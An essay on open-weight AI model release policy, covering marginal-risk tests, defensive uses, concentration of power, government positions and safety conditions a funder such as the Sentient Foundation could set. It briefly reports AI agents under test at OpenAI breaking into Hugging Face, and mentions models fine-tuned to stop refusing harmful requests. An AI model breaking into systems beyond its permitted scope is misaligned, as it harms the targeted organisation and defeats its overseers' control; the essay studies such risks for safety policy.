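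The developer Thinking Machines used this test for its open-weight model Inkling. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organizations early access, and trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that even these versions offered no more help with weapons or hacking than models people could already download, and that releasing Inkling was therefore unlikely to add material risk.

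Withholding a model that is less capable than the best open ones would protect almost nobody, because people can already download a better one. That reasoning doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a new level of capability. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out, so its makers could not argue that an equally good one was already available for download. The existence of an equally good closed model isn't enough to justify the release, because that model's owner can still watch for misuse and cut off users' access.

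The test can also fail gradually. If each of ten releases is 5% more dangerous than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model available at the start. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years ago, would reveal it.

Casper et al. write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. This is a reason for caution with a model that might be the first of its kind, because its developer can delay publishing the weights but can't withdraw them once they are published.

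### Inspection and defense

Much of the evidence against open models comes from research that required access to their weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could examine the weights of models trained this way. O'Brien and colleagues published their models trained on filtered and unfiltered data so others could study the differences.

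This is a strong argument for releasing many models, but it doesn't require releasing the most dangerous ones. A developer could give trusted researchers full access to the weights under supervision. But the developer would then choose its own critics and could drop those who embarrassed it. Having an independent body decide who gets access would solve part of this problem.

Finding a flaw also does less good in an open model than in other open-source software, because people who misuse the model have good reason to refuse a fix, while Linux users generally want security updates.

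Open models can help defenders. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, in its defense. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

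Both are right, but about different defenders. A company like Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model the day it comes out, and a fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Hospitals and small towns often install fixes late, and the lag of a few months between closed and open models gives them a little time to prepare.

The case for defensive use is weakest in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. More copies of the same model would not by themselves shorten clinical trials or build factories.

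### The danger of leaving AI to a few companies

Withholding weights leaves a few companies in control of the strongest AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, told MIT Technology Review that preventing such concentration is the clearest argument for open models. The LessWrong writer danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the urgent danger is that the leading labs will use their private models to build ever more powerful AI, and that open models are too weak to do this. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open models.

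The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this argument, since it began inside a leading closed lab. But publishing the weights of the agents involved would have let anyone else run them too, without making them safer.

The risks of concentrated control and misuse both grow with a model's capability. A company that alone controlled an AGI would have enormous power, and releasing it to everyone would give it to the people most likely to do harm. Open weights are good protection against concentrated control when the model can't do much damage. Beyond that point, public oversight, competition between several developers and guaranteed access to a monitored service would protect people from concentrated control without giving terrorists a private copy. However, these protections would be easier to take away than a model stored on one's own computer.

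### Where companies and governments stand

Few of the main participants want to ban open models outright. Amodei opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July supporting open weights. They argued that closed models aren't inherently safe either. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have a financial interest in the debate, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells chips to everyone.

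Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the risks of open models an area of mutual interest, because the models cross borders and no single developer controls them.

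In November, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, an analysis of how open AI could spread to malicious groups. In it, Lopez Conte (2026) argues that policy has not kept pace. The White House has a voluntary program for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones. Much of the responsibility for managing these risks therefore falls to developers and their funders.

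### A safety mandate without a safety criterion

In February, the Sentient Foundation listed alignment and safety as its first duty. It promised to set standards so that AGI would develop with human values and "appropriate oversight". Four months later, it announced how it would choose projects for the $42 million in *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展*. None of the published criteria concerns safety, although the announcement ends with a description of the Foundation that includes promoting alignment and safety standards.

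The Foundation might still check for risks under another heading, such as a project's effect on the ecosystem. Its advisory council could also ask for a safety review, although the Foundation doesn't mention recruiting experts in biological or computer security to the council. As written, the criteria favor a dangerous model over a safe one that is equally open but less capable.

A safety test would be unnecessary for most applicants, such as those who fix bugs in software for running models. The Foundation could decide which projects to test by how much they would add to what people can already do.

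| What the money pays for | How it could add to the danger | Reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|
| A program that runs models, such as llama.cpp | Makes existing models easier to use | Ordinary software security |
| A dataset | Could teach models a dangerous skill | Screening before publication |
| Agent software, such as ROMA | Could help an existing model finish longer attacks | Tests with and without the software |
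| Further training of an open model | Could add a skill the original lacks | Comparison with the original |
| A new model well behind the best open ones | Adds little to what people can download | A short evaluation |
| A new model near or ahead of the best open ones | Could give everyone a new level of ability | Data filtering, outside evaluation and staged release |

Agent software deserves attention even though it looks harmless. GLM-5.2 tended to fail at long attacks, and ROMA is designed for long tasks. There is no sign that anyone has used ROMA for attacks, and keeping it secret would achieve little because so many alternatives exist. But a funder should know whether a new framework lets a model finish attacks it would otherwise only get halfway through.

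The case in the last row of the table is plausible, because the Foundation could afford a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, and a much smaller grant could pay for improving an existing model. Because funders and investors provide the capital for these models, the Centre for Future Generations addresses some of its recommendations to them as well as to developers.

### Conditions a funder could set

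The Foundation could require anyone who trains a highly capable model to test it without its safeguards before release. The developer and the Foundation should agree in advance on which results would stop the release. Otherwise, they would decide what counts as too dangerous after they had paid for the model and begun to look forward to publishing it.

The Foundation could use part of each large grant to pay outside testers, without needing its own laboratory. Thinking Machines brought in four outside organizations for its testing. Like the testing proposals Amodei supports, a testing requirement could exempt less capable models, which would spare most small teams.

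Developers who train a model from scratch could also filter its data. If the second check in *Deep Ignorance* took the same share of a $10 million training run as it did in the paper, it would cost about $83,000. Requiring this would not help with a model adapted from Qwen or Kimi, because those models have already learned from unfiltered or only partly filtered text. A team adapting one could at least keep dangerous material out of the data it adds.

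Staged release would give defenders time to prepare. Z.ai first let approved security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely, and finally published the weights. Thinking Machines suggests an intermediate stage in which customers can train a model on the developer's servers, so the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. Each step should depend on what the developer learned from the previous one. A fixed two-week delay helps a large software company prepare, but probably not a hospital.

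These conditions would work only if a developer whose model tested as dangerous could withhold it and keep the grant. The Foundation's one-component rule allows this, because a recipient could keep the weights private, publish the training software and test results, and still qualify. The Foundation would have to say so in the grant agreement, before the developer found a problem.
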